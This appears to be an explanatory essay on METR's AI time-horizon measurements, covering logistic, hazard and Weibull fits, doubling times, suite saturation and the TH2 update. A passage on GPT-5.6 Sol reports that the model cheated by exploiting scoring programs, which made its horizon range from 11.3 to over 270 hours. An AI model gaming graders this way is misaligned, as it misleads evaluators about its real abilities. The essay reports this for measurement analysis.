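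These are good reasons for not publishing the number, but they do not answer Marcus's point that nobody knows how fast it is growing. METR expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons do. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR reads both horizons off the same curve. If *b* stays about the same from one model to the next, the two must grow at about the same rate.

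Whether 50% is too low depends on how the model is used. A programmer who can check a result in five minutes may gain from an agent that fails half the time. Someone who wants to leave the agent unsupervised needs the 99% horizon, and the estimate of that horizon depends heavily on which curve is fitted.

### Half-lives and hazard rates

One way to estimate an agent's 99% horizon from its 50% horizon is to make an assumption about why agents fail. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. He borrowed the idea from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, where this chance is called the hazard rate. If the hazard rate is constant, the agent's success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, like the number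 of undecayed atoms in a radioactive sample over time, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life.

In Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The horizon for success rate *p* is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln *p* / ln 0.5. This factor is 0.32 for 80% success, about 1/7 for 90% and about 1/70 for 99%. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

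Ord's explanation was that a long task is a chain of steps, all of which the agent must get right, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. Judging by eye, his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. It did not fit the results for people. They succeeded half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and under a constant hazard rate their success rate would have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord noted that this could be because people correct their errors better, or because METR had pooled people of different abilities.

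Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption of a constant hazard rate by fitting a Weibull curve, which has a second parameter, *k*, that sets how the rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls over time if *k* is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Agents do better than he had predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

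The Weibull curve does not fit better than METR's logistic curve, however. Hamilton compared the two on 14 models and each won on seven. They nearly coincide in the middle, where there is plenty of data, and separate at the ends. The following figures apply each curve to a model with GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes, using 0.6 as a typical *k*:

| Curve | Success on one-hour tasks | Success on eight-hour tasks | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
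|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic | 66% | 26% | 25 min | 29 s |
| Constant hazard | 74% | 9% | 44 min | 2 min |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 66% | 23% | 21 min | 7 s |

In Ord's comparison, the gap is even larger at 99%, where the Weibull horizon is one twentieth as long as the logistic one. He slightly prefers the Weibull as more plausible, but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

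Hamilton and Ord also concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has survived the early part of a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that no horizon curve can support this, because averaging over easy and hard tasks can make the hazard rate (the risk of failure per unit of time) appear to fall even when it is constant within each task. This is an old point in survival analysis, and Ord had mentioned it in a footnote in 2025. Suppose that an agent has a constant hazard rate within each task, with a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 8 hours on the other half. Average success then drops from 100% to 58% over the first hour of task length, a relative loss of 42%. Between four and five hours it drops only from 36% to 32%, a relative loss of about 9%, because nearly all the remaining successes come from the easier tasks. Zhao also proves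 that a hazard rate that rises within tasks can produce the same curves.

Repeated runs provide information that the curve does not. Under a constant hazard rate, a model is as likely to succeed twice at a task as to succeed once at a task twice as long, so the horizon for two successes out of two should be half the ordinary horizon. If it is more than half, the hazard rate may be rising. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model in METR's data. For the five best models on TH1, the results contradicted both a constant and a falling rate.

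This second finding is fragile. On TH1.1, it held for nine of the ten best models in the main analysis, but for none when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people. The method also assumes that runs of the same task are independent once its difficulty is fixed, and that a long task is like a short one continued for longer. The second assumption cannot be tested with METR's data, because METR never ran the same task at several lengths. Even if the finding holds, it could mean that difficulty grows faster than human time rather than that agents deteriorate as they work. The paper is a single-author preprint. Zhao says that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, and that he checked the proofs and results himself.

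Zhao argues that a horizon curve does not show where in a task an agent goes wrong, or whether it recovers from mistakes. This argument does not depend on these results and seems right, because the curve describes only how success varies between tasks of different lengths.

### The error of March 2026

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software penalized steep slopes when fitting curves. Such a penalty, known as regularization, is meant to keep a fit from following random noise, but this one was strong enough to make every curve too shallow. According to METR, this made the 50% horizons of strong models too long and those of weak models too short, and generally lowered the 80% horizons of all models. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

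Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon of any model at the time, and its corrected value is 11 hours 59 minutes. If the error had inflated it by the largest amount METR mentions, the earlier figure would have been about 15 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was especially sensitive to the error because the model was close to the limit of the suite, which has no task longer than 30 hours. There were few failures on long tasks to fix the far end of the curve, so the slope depends largely on the short tasks.

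The penalty also affects the worked example, because METR published GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes before the correction. Zhao's fit to the TH1 data gives GPT-5 a steeper slope, equivalent to a *b* of about 0.77. With the same 50% horizon, this slope would give an 80% horizon of about 39 minutes and a predicted success rate of 20% on eight-hour tasks. The penalty probably explains part of the difference, but Zhao also used a different selection of runs from METR's.

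Correcting the error did not remove the problem of shallow curves. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. These failures are so improbable under a steep curve that each one makes the fitted curve shallower. METR demonstrated this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. A model that did better on short tasks and no worse on long ones would therefore have had a shorter headline horizon.

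METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the results. The 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. A logistic curve with the same slope for all models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. METR's figures imply that this method gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes. The choice between two defensible curves therefore changed the estimate more than METR's correction of its error did.

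METR also estimated the effect of errors in the human times. It has probably overestimated several of the longest recorded times, which lengthens the horizons of the best models. METR added artificial errors of increasing size, recorded how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. For Opus 4.6 this gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR could not rule out a true reduction of anywhere from nothing to 60%. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts instead lengthens horizons. Most of these variations stay inside METR's published confidence intervals, but this reflects the width of the intervals more than the accuracy of the estimate.

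### Letting the curve bend

METR's standard curve assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount with each doubling of human time. Nguyen and Fithian found that this doesn't hold for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. They replaced log₂ *t* in the formula with a spline, a flexible curve that in this case never turns downward. METR had also tried flexible curves, but fitted a separate one to each model. Nguyen and Fithian used one shape for all 26 systems, which gave them far more data to estimate it from.

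They also fitted a more elaborate model using item-response theory. In this model, a task's difficulty is the value predicted from how long it takes humans, plus a deviation shared by its task family and a deviation specific to the task. The model also accounts for the agreement between repeated runs of a task, so these runs add less evidence than independent ones would.

To test the two versions, they divided the 79 families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. They used four measures of accuracy and three ways of weighting the tasks, which gave twelve comparisons. In all twelve, both versions were more accurate than the logistic curve with a shared slope, and that curve was more accurate than METR's standard method in eleven.

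The gains came mostly from GPT-4-era systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the new method barely changes the flagship figures of 2026.

According to Nguyen and Fithian, a system with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a 4-minute horizon, whatever the length of the task. Comparing their horizons can therefore exaggerate the difference in their performance. As far as the current tasks show, this problem does not affect comparisons between models with horizons of several hours.

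Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each system without converting it into human time. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores almost matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). The published horizons were closer to these scores than to the horizons from the improved method. The chart therefore seems to be a good record of ability on METR's tasks, even where its labels in minutes are wrong. For example, one 2023 model may have been somewhat better than another without having a horizon exactly twice as long.

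The same problem could return with longer tasks. The line relating difficulty to task length is close to straight between 30 minutes and about 30 hours, but it may not stay straight for tasks of several days or weeks. If difficulty levels off there, a modest improvement in the models will raise horizons sharply, and a fit that assumes a straight line will not show why.

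## Fitting a doubling time

METR's chart plots each model's horizon against the date on which its developer announced it. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. Kwa and colleagues fit that line by ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared vertical distances between the points and the line:

log₂ *h* = *a* + *b* × *d*

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and *d* is the release date in days. The horizon gains *b* doublings a day, so the doubling time is 1/*b* days. For the frontier models from GPT-2 to o3, the doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

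METR fits the line only to frontier models, the most capable of their time. A small, cheap model released late would pull the end of the line down even if the best systems were improving as fast as before. By January 2026 METR had TH1 horizons for 33 models and treated 17 of them as state of the art. OpenAI no longer offers the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR ran the closest substitutes and plotted the results at the originals' release dates.

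Two models are enough to estimate a rough doubling time. On TH1.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) has a horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) has a horizon of 320 minutes. The horizon grew by a factor of 5.3 in 273 days, which is 2.4 doublings, or about 113 days per doubling.

GPT-5 came out between the two, in August 2025, with a horizon of 214 minutes. The doubling time is 89 days before its release and 188 days after. These figures don't establish that the pace of progress suddenly halved, because GPT-5's confidence interval runs from 117 to 480 minutes. If the estimate is somewhat too high, the first stretch looks too fast and the second too slow. A fit over many models reduces the effect of such errors and also includes models from outside the nine months. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new tasks, and from there to Claude 3.7 Sonnet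 each doubling took only about 80 days. METR's line through all the frontier models since 2024 gives a doubling time of 89 days.

### The starting year

When METR introduced TH1.1 in January 2026, it published doubling times, in days, for three starting years (95% intervals in brackets, where METR gave them):

| Models released from | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5, using TH1 values for models before 2023 |
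| 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) |
| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

The horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. A doubling time from METR is therefore hard to interpret without the starting year of the fit.

The figures in the 2019 row agree closely partly because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so both columns use the same horizons for them. These models are also the furthest in time from the rest, which gives them the most influence on the slope.

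### How the new tasks moved the trend

TH1.1 is a useful test of how much the trend depends on the choice of tasks, because METR measured some of the same models on this suite and the previous one. TH1.1 added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more.

On the new suite, the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. The later GPT-4 version, from November 2023, went from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and GPT-5 went from 138 minutes to 214. These two models came out 640 days apart, so the doubling time between them is 159 days on the old suite and 109 days on the new one.

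The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Neither GPT-4 version contributed to this, because both date from 2023. GPT-4o does count toward the post-2024 trend, and its horizon dropped from about 9 minutes to 5 or 6. METR also refitted the trend with 11 frontier models instead of 17, and the new evaluation software had a small effect.

The horizons of the older models probably moved so much because they lie between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for the models. A small change in success rate can therefore shift the horizon a lot.

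METR says the new doubling time since 2023 falls inside the old confidence interval, but concedes that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval reflects how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and TH1.1 kept 155 of the old 170. METR attributes the probable difference in difficulty between the two suites to its lack of a rigid rule for selecting tasks.

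### The shape of the curve

Kwa and colleagues compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves. In a linear curve the horizon gains the same number of minutes every year, in an exponential it multiplies by the same factor every year, and in a hyperbolic curve it rises to infinity by a particular date. The exponential fitted very well, with an R² of at least 0.96, and the other two fitted poorly.

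Kwa and colleagues did not fit more flexible curves, because with only 12 frontier models an extra parameter would mostly fit noise. A double exponential, in which the growth rate also grows, includes the ordinary exponential as a limiting case, so it should fit at least about as well. The early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential, so the fit does not rule out a plateau. Kwa and colleagues expect growth to become faster than exponential at some point if anyone builds an AI that can do every task human experts can, however long, because that AI's horizon would be infinite.

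Jonas Moss tried the more flexible curves in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. He estimated task difficulty and model ability together, and fitted four paths for ability over time. His "linear" path is METR's exponential, because his ability scale corresponds to the logarithm of human time. The quadratic path accelerates, the power law can accelerate or slow down, and the saturating path levels off. On the TH1.1 data, all four did about equally well on a standard measure of how accurately a fit predicts results left out of it.

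The linear path gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. Moss considers this interval too narrow because he treated the human times as exact. The paths separate soon after the data end. The linear path reaches a one-month horizon about ten months later than the quadratic one, and the saturating path almost never reaches it. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, but his estimate of that date did not move from his prior assumptions, so the data contained no information about it.

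Thomas Kwa replied that METR's data go back to 2019 and that some of these curves would fit the earlier years badly. He guessed that an exponential or a slightly steeper power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then repeated the analysis with the older models included. The four curves still fitted about equally well, but the older models introduced a kink that a single smooth curve did not fit well. Moss had thought a line with a bend around the release of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, looked better than a straight one, but he did not fit the bent line.

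Moss's argument shows that the exponential's good fit does not justify inferring a particular long-run curve, but it does not make every curve equally plausible. His power-law fit did not support growth slower than exponential, and no one in the exchange argued that time horizons grow by a constant number of minutes per year.

### The case for a break in 2024

A straight line fitted to the whole period would be misleading if growth had sped up partway through. Kwa and colleagues suggest that it may have, because since 2024 laboratories have trained models to carry out long sequences of actions using reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching a correct result. They think this training is more likely to cause a lasting increase in the growth rate than a one-time gain from easy improvements.

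The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* argues that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since. It also cites the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score and has risen about twice as fast since early 2024 as it did before. The index does not use human times, so errors in METR's timing cannot explain the agreement. Witkin's objection that laboratories train heavily for public benchmarks still applies to the index.

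However, the post seems to date METR's figures a year too late. It gives a doubling time of four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and three months for models from 2025 alone. METR's table gives similar values, but for models since 2023 and since 2024.

The direct statistical evidence that the trend sped up in 2024 is thin. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lies above the long-run trend with a p-value of 0.006, but this result concerns one model and doesn't test whether the slope changed. Their data included only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025, and they left testing for a break in the trend (a change-point analysis) to future work. Such a test matters because people chose 2024 after looking at the chart, and almost any noisy series has some date after which it seems to speed up.

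The slower trend in the early years was also measured on different tasks. In its first analysis, METR used only HCAST and RE-Bench, and found doubling times of about six months for models from 2023 and 2024 and about three months for models from 2024 alone. That period was too short to extrapolate from reliably, so METR added the SWAA tasks to extend the chart back to 2019. Kwa and colleagues saw a jump in success rates between the SWAA tasks and the longer ones. The two sets of tasks meet close to the supposed break in the trend, which makes the comparison of slopes less certain.

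Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but the flat stretch they identify offers another partial explanation for the apparent acceleration. In 2024 the best models crossed much of the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where modest improvements in ability produced large increases in the horizon. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the horizon was already above 30 minutes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 and still doubled about every 113 days. Growth in 2025 therefore seems to have been faster than the long-run trend, though the 89-day figure may overstate the change.

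A lasting change of slope is harder to establish than a temporary jump. A commenter on the forum post observed that 80% horizons stagnated after GPT-4, rose quickly with reinforcement learning, and returned to roughly their old slope after o3, but from a higher level. The post's author replied that the 50% chart had no such clear slowdown, but expected growth to return to its old pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large share of computing budgets. In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, an independent series from June 2023 to February 2026, a single curve fits very well. But the series covers only a few months before 2024 and uses language models instead of timed people.

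Results from 2026 favour the faster trend but don't settle the matter. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster recalls that the 2019–2025 trend implied a best horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February. But Lee notes that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, two and a half months of growth would give about 7 hours at the old rate and about 9.6 at the new one, both well inside that interval.

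The same question arises about late 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's study at Anthropic found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The study used Anthropic's own benchmark index, not the time horizon. METR cautioned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the ratio. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no change in the rate. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, but outsiders cannot run those models to check.

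### Which errors cancel

If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the fitted line moves up or down, but its slope, and therefore the doubling time, does not change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 would still be 2.4 doublings apart if their true horizons were 30 and 160 minutes. Many errors in METR's data are roughly of this kind, which is why Kwa and colleagues put the error on the doubling time at only about 19%. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, far less than the horizons did.

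The doubling time is also nearly the same for 80% horizons (204 days) as for 50% horizons (207 days), although METR reads both off the same logistic curves. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* says that many other curves produce the same exponential trend.

Errors in the doubling time affect forecasts much more than errors in the current horizon. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a horizon that must double eight times to reach one month, at 218 days per doubling. If the current horizon is really half as long as METR estimated, reaching one month takes one more doubling, or 0.6 years longer. If each doubling really takes twice as long, reaching one month takes 4.8 years longer.

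An error changes the slope of the fitted line when it affects short and long tasks differently. This happened when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified. Its annotators underestimated how long the easiest repairs would take METR's contractors, which mainly shortened the weaker models' horizons. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks but 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, while o1 had 39 and 51 minutes. The doubling time was about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. ErnestScribbler warned that any tendency to give harder tasks to stronger baseliners would flatten METR's line and lengthen the doubling time.

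Errors that grow as models improve have a similar effect. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting the curve-fitting mistake shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones' by less. Noise in the human times made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, but may have considerably inflated Opus 4.6's. Such errors distort short trends most. Cutting only the last point by 20% would lengthen the 113-day doubling time in the two-model example to 130 days, but would change a two-point estimate from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 by only about 2%.

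The definition of success can also change the slope. The human-relative horizon in *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* doubled much faster than the 50% horizon because it requires a lower success rate on longer tasks.

Heavier training on benchmark-like tasks would also make the line overstate how fast general ability is growing. Agreement with other benchmarks would not rule this out if, as Witkin argues in a comment on Transformer, laboratories train for those too. Naam claims that the gap between METR's trend and real work is widening. He reports that at 80% success, the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. Refitting METR's data cannot settle whether he is right, because the data contain only METR's tasks.

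## Measuring models that solve most of the tasks

METR can extend its trend only by measuring the newest models, which became difficult in 2026 because they solved most of the tasks. Conventional benchmarks saturate predictably. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score higher without cheating, and the remaining differences may be noise. METR's horizon has no such maximum. As a model comes close to solving every task in the suite, its estimated horizon keeps growing, but the range of values consistent with its results grows much faster.

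### How the upper bound disappears

Successes on long tasks are evidence that a model's horizon isn't short, but only failures limit how long the estimate can be. If a model never failed, the data would set no upper limit, because a curve that crosses 50% success at a longer task length would always fit slightly better.

A simplified example shows how quickly the limit goes. Suppose that a suite has five tasks of 20 hours each, and ignore all shorter tasks. Suppose also that the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, which is close to the slope calculated earlier for GPT-5. The best-fitting horizon then depends on how many of the five tasks the model solves:

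| Tasks solved | Best-fitting 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4 hours |
| 2 of 5 | 12.5 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 32 hours |
| 4 of 5 | 99 hours |
| 5 of 5 | no upper limit |

Each additional success makes the estimated horizon about two and a half to three times as long, until the fifth leaves the estimate with no upper limit. Even the 99-hour estimate is very uncertain. A model with a true horizon of 64 hours would solve exactly four of the five tasks 38% of the time, and a model with a true horizon four times as long, 256 hours, would do so 33% of the time. Solving four tasks therefore hardly distinguishes the two models.

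Shorter tasks do little to separate these two models. On one-hour tasks the first should succeed 97.3% of the time and the second 99.2%, and a few faulty tasks would hide that difference. Running the same five tasks more times would not help much either, because repeated runs of a task tend to have the same result.

METR's confidence intervals widen for a related reason. METR bootstraps them from random samples of task families, and with 80 families, any given family is missing from about 37% of the samples. If all of a model's failures on long tasks come from three families, nearly 5% of the samples will contain none of the three, and the curves fitted to those samples can cross 50% at an enormous task length. Only the highest 2.5% of the samples lie above the upper end of a 95% interval, so these samples alone can push that end very far out.

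### Claude Opus 4.6

METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 was about twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 66 hours, was 5.5 times the estimate, compared with 2.3 times for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had presented tighter estimates for the strongest models as a main benefit of the enlarged suite, but that benefit lasted for less than three months of new releases.

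The results on long tasks show why. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, whose author works at METR, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five.

The estimate was about 14 and a half hours before METR corrected its curve-fitting error. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed it to 8 or 20 hours. An increase from 8 to 20 hours is more than one doubling, but it would be a mistake to read it as progress when it could come from one task.

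Lee nevertheless thinks Opus 4.6 is clearly better than earlier models, and that only the size of the improvement is uncertain. Comparing two models directly on the same tasks can show which is better even when their intervals overlap, because much of the intervals' width comes from the choice of tasks. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 attempted the same tasks, so they can be compared this way even though the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval is below GPT-5.2's estimate of roughly 6 hours.

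### Claude Mythos Preview and the 16-hour limit

METR gave only a lower bound for the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, "at least 16 hours". Of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, 5 take people 16 hours or more. To measure a horizon of 40 hours, for example, METR would need many tasks on both sides of that length, but the suite has none longer than about 30 hours.

METR's chart warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, but measurements below that limit can also be unreliable. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is under 16 hours, yet its interval extends to four times the limit. The limit is better understood as the length above which METR no longer vouches for even a rough value.

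METR's bound for Mythos Preview implies success on about half or more of tasks that take people 16 hours. The newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* included METR's caution about noise but understated the result, saying only that the model completed some tasks of roughly that length. Weaker models also complete some of these tasks. The curve calculated earlier for GPT-5, whose horizon was 137 minutes, predicts success on about 17% of them.

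A lower bound is hard to use in a trend. Models with true horizons of 16 hours and 100 hours would both appear as "at least 16 hours", although they are more than two and a half doublings apart. Anyone who plots Mythos Preview at exactly 16 hours and fits a line through it may find a slowdown caused by the limits of the task suite.

METR's chart also omits some recent models. After adding Mythos Preview, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as lacking a time horizon. It cites limited capacity and warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models, so a gap in the chart is not evidence that progress has paused.

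### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR published three values for the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The differences come from how METR scores runs in which the model cheated. The horizon is shortest if those runs count as failures and longest if they count as successes. Dropping them from the fit would give a value in between.

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimated later in the year, that difference equals more than 16 months of progress.

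METR did not regard any of the values as robust. Two are far above 16 hours, where the suite provides almost no evidence. The value of 11.3 hours is within the suite's range, but it counts runs in which the model cheated as failures, which assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly. A capable model may instead exploit a scoring program simply because the exploit is quicker. Counting these runs as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out could make the model look too strong, since it may cheat mainly when it is stuck.

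Cheating affects the estimated horizon so much because the suite is nearly saturated. In the example with five tasks, counting two failures as successes lengthens the horizon from 12.5 to 99 hours. With fifty long tasks, two disputed results would change it far less. Until METR has such a suite, quoting only one of Sol's three values is misleading.

### The price of longer tasks

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks. METR said in its February report that it had to build new tasks because most of those behind the original horizons took contractors 8 hours or less. Lee suggests tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours, which he thinks would keep the measure useful for at least a couple more years.

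Timing people on such tasks is expensive. METR pays contractors at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. People succeeded in only about half their attempts at the longer tasks in TH1. At that rate, three successful timings would take about six attempts and cost up to $48,000, and thirty such tasks would cost about $1.4 million. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough people, because many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to spend several weeks on a test.

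Some evidence about longer work does not require a timed suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* points to agents that have written a browser or a C compiler, or ported a very large game, work that would take one person many weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than a naive reading of the agents' horizons would suggest. The author concluded that by the end of 2026 agents would probably succeed more than half the time on 24-hour tasks.

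These projects are evidence that agents can complete long tasks, but they cannot replace a measured time horizon. People publicise projects that turn out well, so the examples do not show how often similar attempts fail. The projects are also unusually well specified. A programmer can compare a ported game with the original, and can check a compiler by running the programs it produces.

### The update of November 2026

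METR responded to saturation with TH2. Kinniment and colleagues introduced it in an update on public models that concentrates on abilities that matter for automating AI research and development. They write in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Across TH1.1 and TH2 combined, METR found that the horizon doubled about every 3.6 months (about 110 days), or a tenfold increase in a year. The new figure lies between METR's January estimates for models released since 2024 and since 2023. METR's original figure was about seven months, not the four months that Newsroom America attributes to the original chart.

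The new doubling time is evidence that models' progress was not confined to tasks of a few hours. If models could not manage much longer tasks, their horizons should have stopped growing once METR added them, but the combined trend stayed close to the recent pace. Progress may not be equally fast on all kinds of long work, because the horizon still comes from tasks with a clear test of success.

METR also introduced a second index, which it calls MCI and calculates with a separate statistical model.

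### Estimated hours instead of measured ones

METR had already estimated, rather than measured, the human times for most of the longest tasks in TH1.1, and TH2 adds tasks with much longer estimates. A two-hour horizon is based mainly on how long contractors took to finish tasks of about that length. For a task that nobody has timed, "100 hours" is a prediction of how long a skilled person would need.

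METR can still rank models after switching to estimates of how long tasks take humans. If one model solves more of the same long tasks than another, it is stronger on those tasks even if every estimate is wrong. Each model's time horizon in hours is less certain because it depends on those estimates.

Estimates also leave out how often people fail. When METR times people, it learns how many fail and how long the others take, whereas an estimate gives only a guess at the time. A reader told that a model succeeds on half of all 100-hour tasks may therefore consider it mediocre or superhuman, depending on how many professionals they think would finish.

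The doubling time, which ErnestScribbler found robust on the existing tasks, is also less certain, because a new group of very long tasks could introduce an error that affects only the latest models. If measured horizons double every 3.6 months, they double about 3.3 times in a year. If METR has estimated the longest tasks at twice their true length, the newest horizons are also twice as long as they should be, so one of those doublings is an error and the true doubling time is about 5.1 months. If METR has estimated them at half their true length, the measurements miss one doubling and the true doubling time is about 2.8 months.

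Even perfectly accurate estimates would not rule out another flat stretch, in which longer tasks are hardly more difficult for the models. Fithian therefore recommended interpreting horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially when benchmarks add longer tasks. METR's November update includes an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics.

A long horizon on TH2 is a credible sign that a model is stronger than its predecessors. But because it relies on estimated human times, its value in hours depends more on METR's judgement than the early horizons did. That value should be treated as more uncertain than one with an equally wide interval based on timed attempts.

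### Weaker results on costlier tasks

In METR's update, models did less well on costlier tasks. A suite made up mostly of cheap tasks, which are the easiest to collect in large numbers, may therefore overstate what models can do. Naam argues that METR's chart greatly overstates performance in real research, but he credits METR with understanding this gap and working to improve its tests.

Laboratory data also suggest that success rates are lower outside such suites. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on its own projects. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

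A rough calculation converts these percentages into time horizons. It assumes that tasks in the two groups take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale. A logistic curve through the two October figures then crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes. The October horizon is less than one seventh of METR's lower bound for Mythos Preview, but the increase since March corresponds to a doubling about every five months.

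Two points determine a logistic curve, so there is no way to check the fit. The success rates and human times are also OpenAI's own estimates, and its tasks are not METR's. The calculation is still useful because it separates the level of performance from its rate of growth. Performance on OpenAI's research tasks can be far below the level on METR's chart and still grow at a rate not very different from METR's trend. Naam found much slower growth, but used 80% success and a shorter period.

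Task length alone does not explain OpenAI's results. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models.

### Tasks that require judgment

METR also tested models on work that no program can grade. In one task, the models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The task is realistic because designing evaluations is part of METR's own job. A useful evaluation must measure something that matters, and its designer has to anticipate how a model could pass without having the ability being tested.

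Newsroom America reports that METR employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, while another account quotes METR's phrase "borderline-useful". Both can be accurate if the best designs came close to being useful but fell short, though the first report would then make the failure sound more complete than it was.

How bad this result is also depends on how well people would do. Many first proposals by human researchers probably fail too, and METR's staff may judge work in their own specialty strictly. A second task, in which models scored philosophical arguments, allows a clearer comparison, and the models did worse than humans. Philosophy differs from AI research, but both often require people to judge whether an idea is sound before any experiment can settle the question.

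Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming UC Berkeley professor, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and said a fuller understanding would require much more work.

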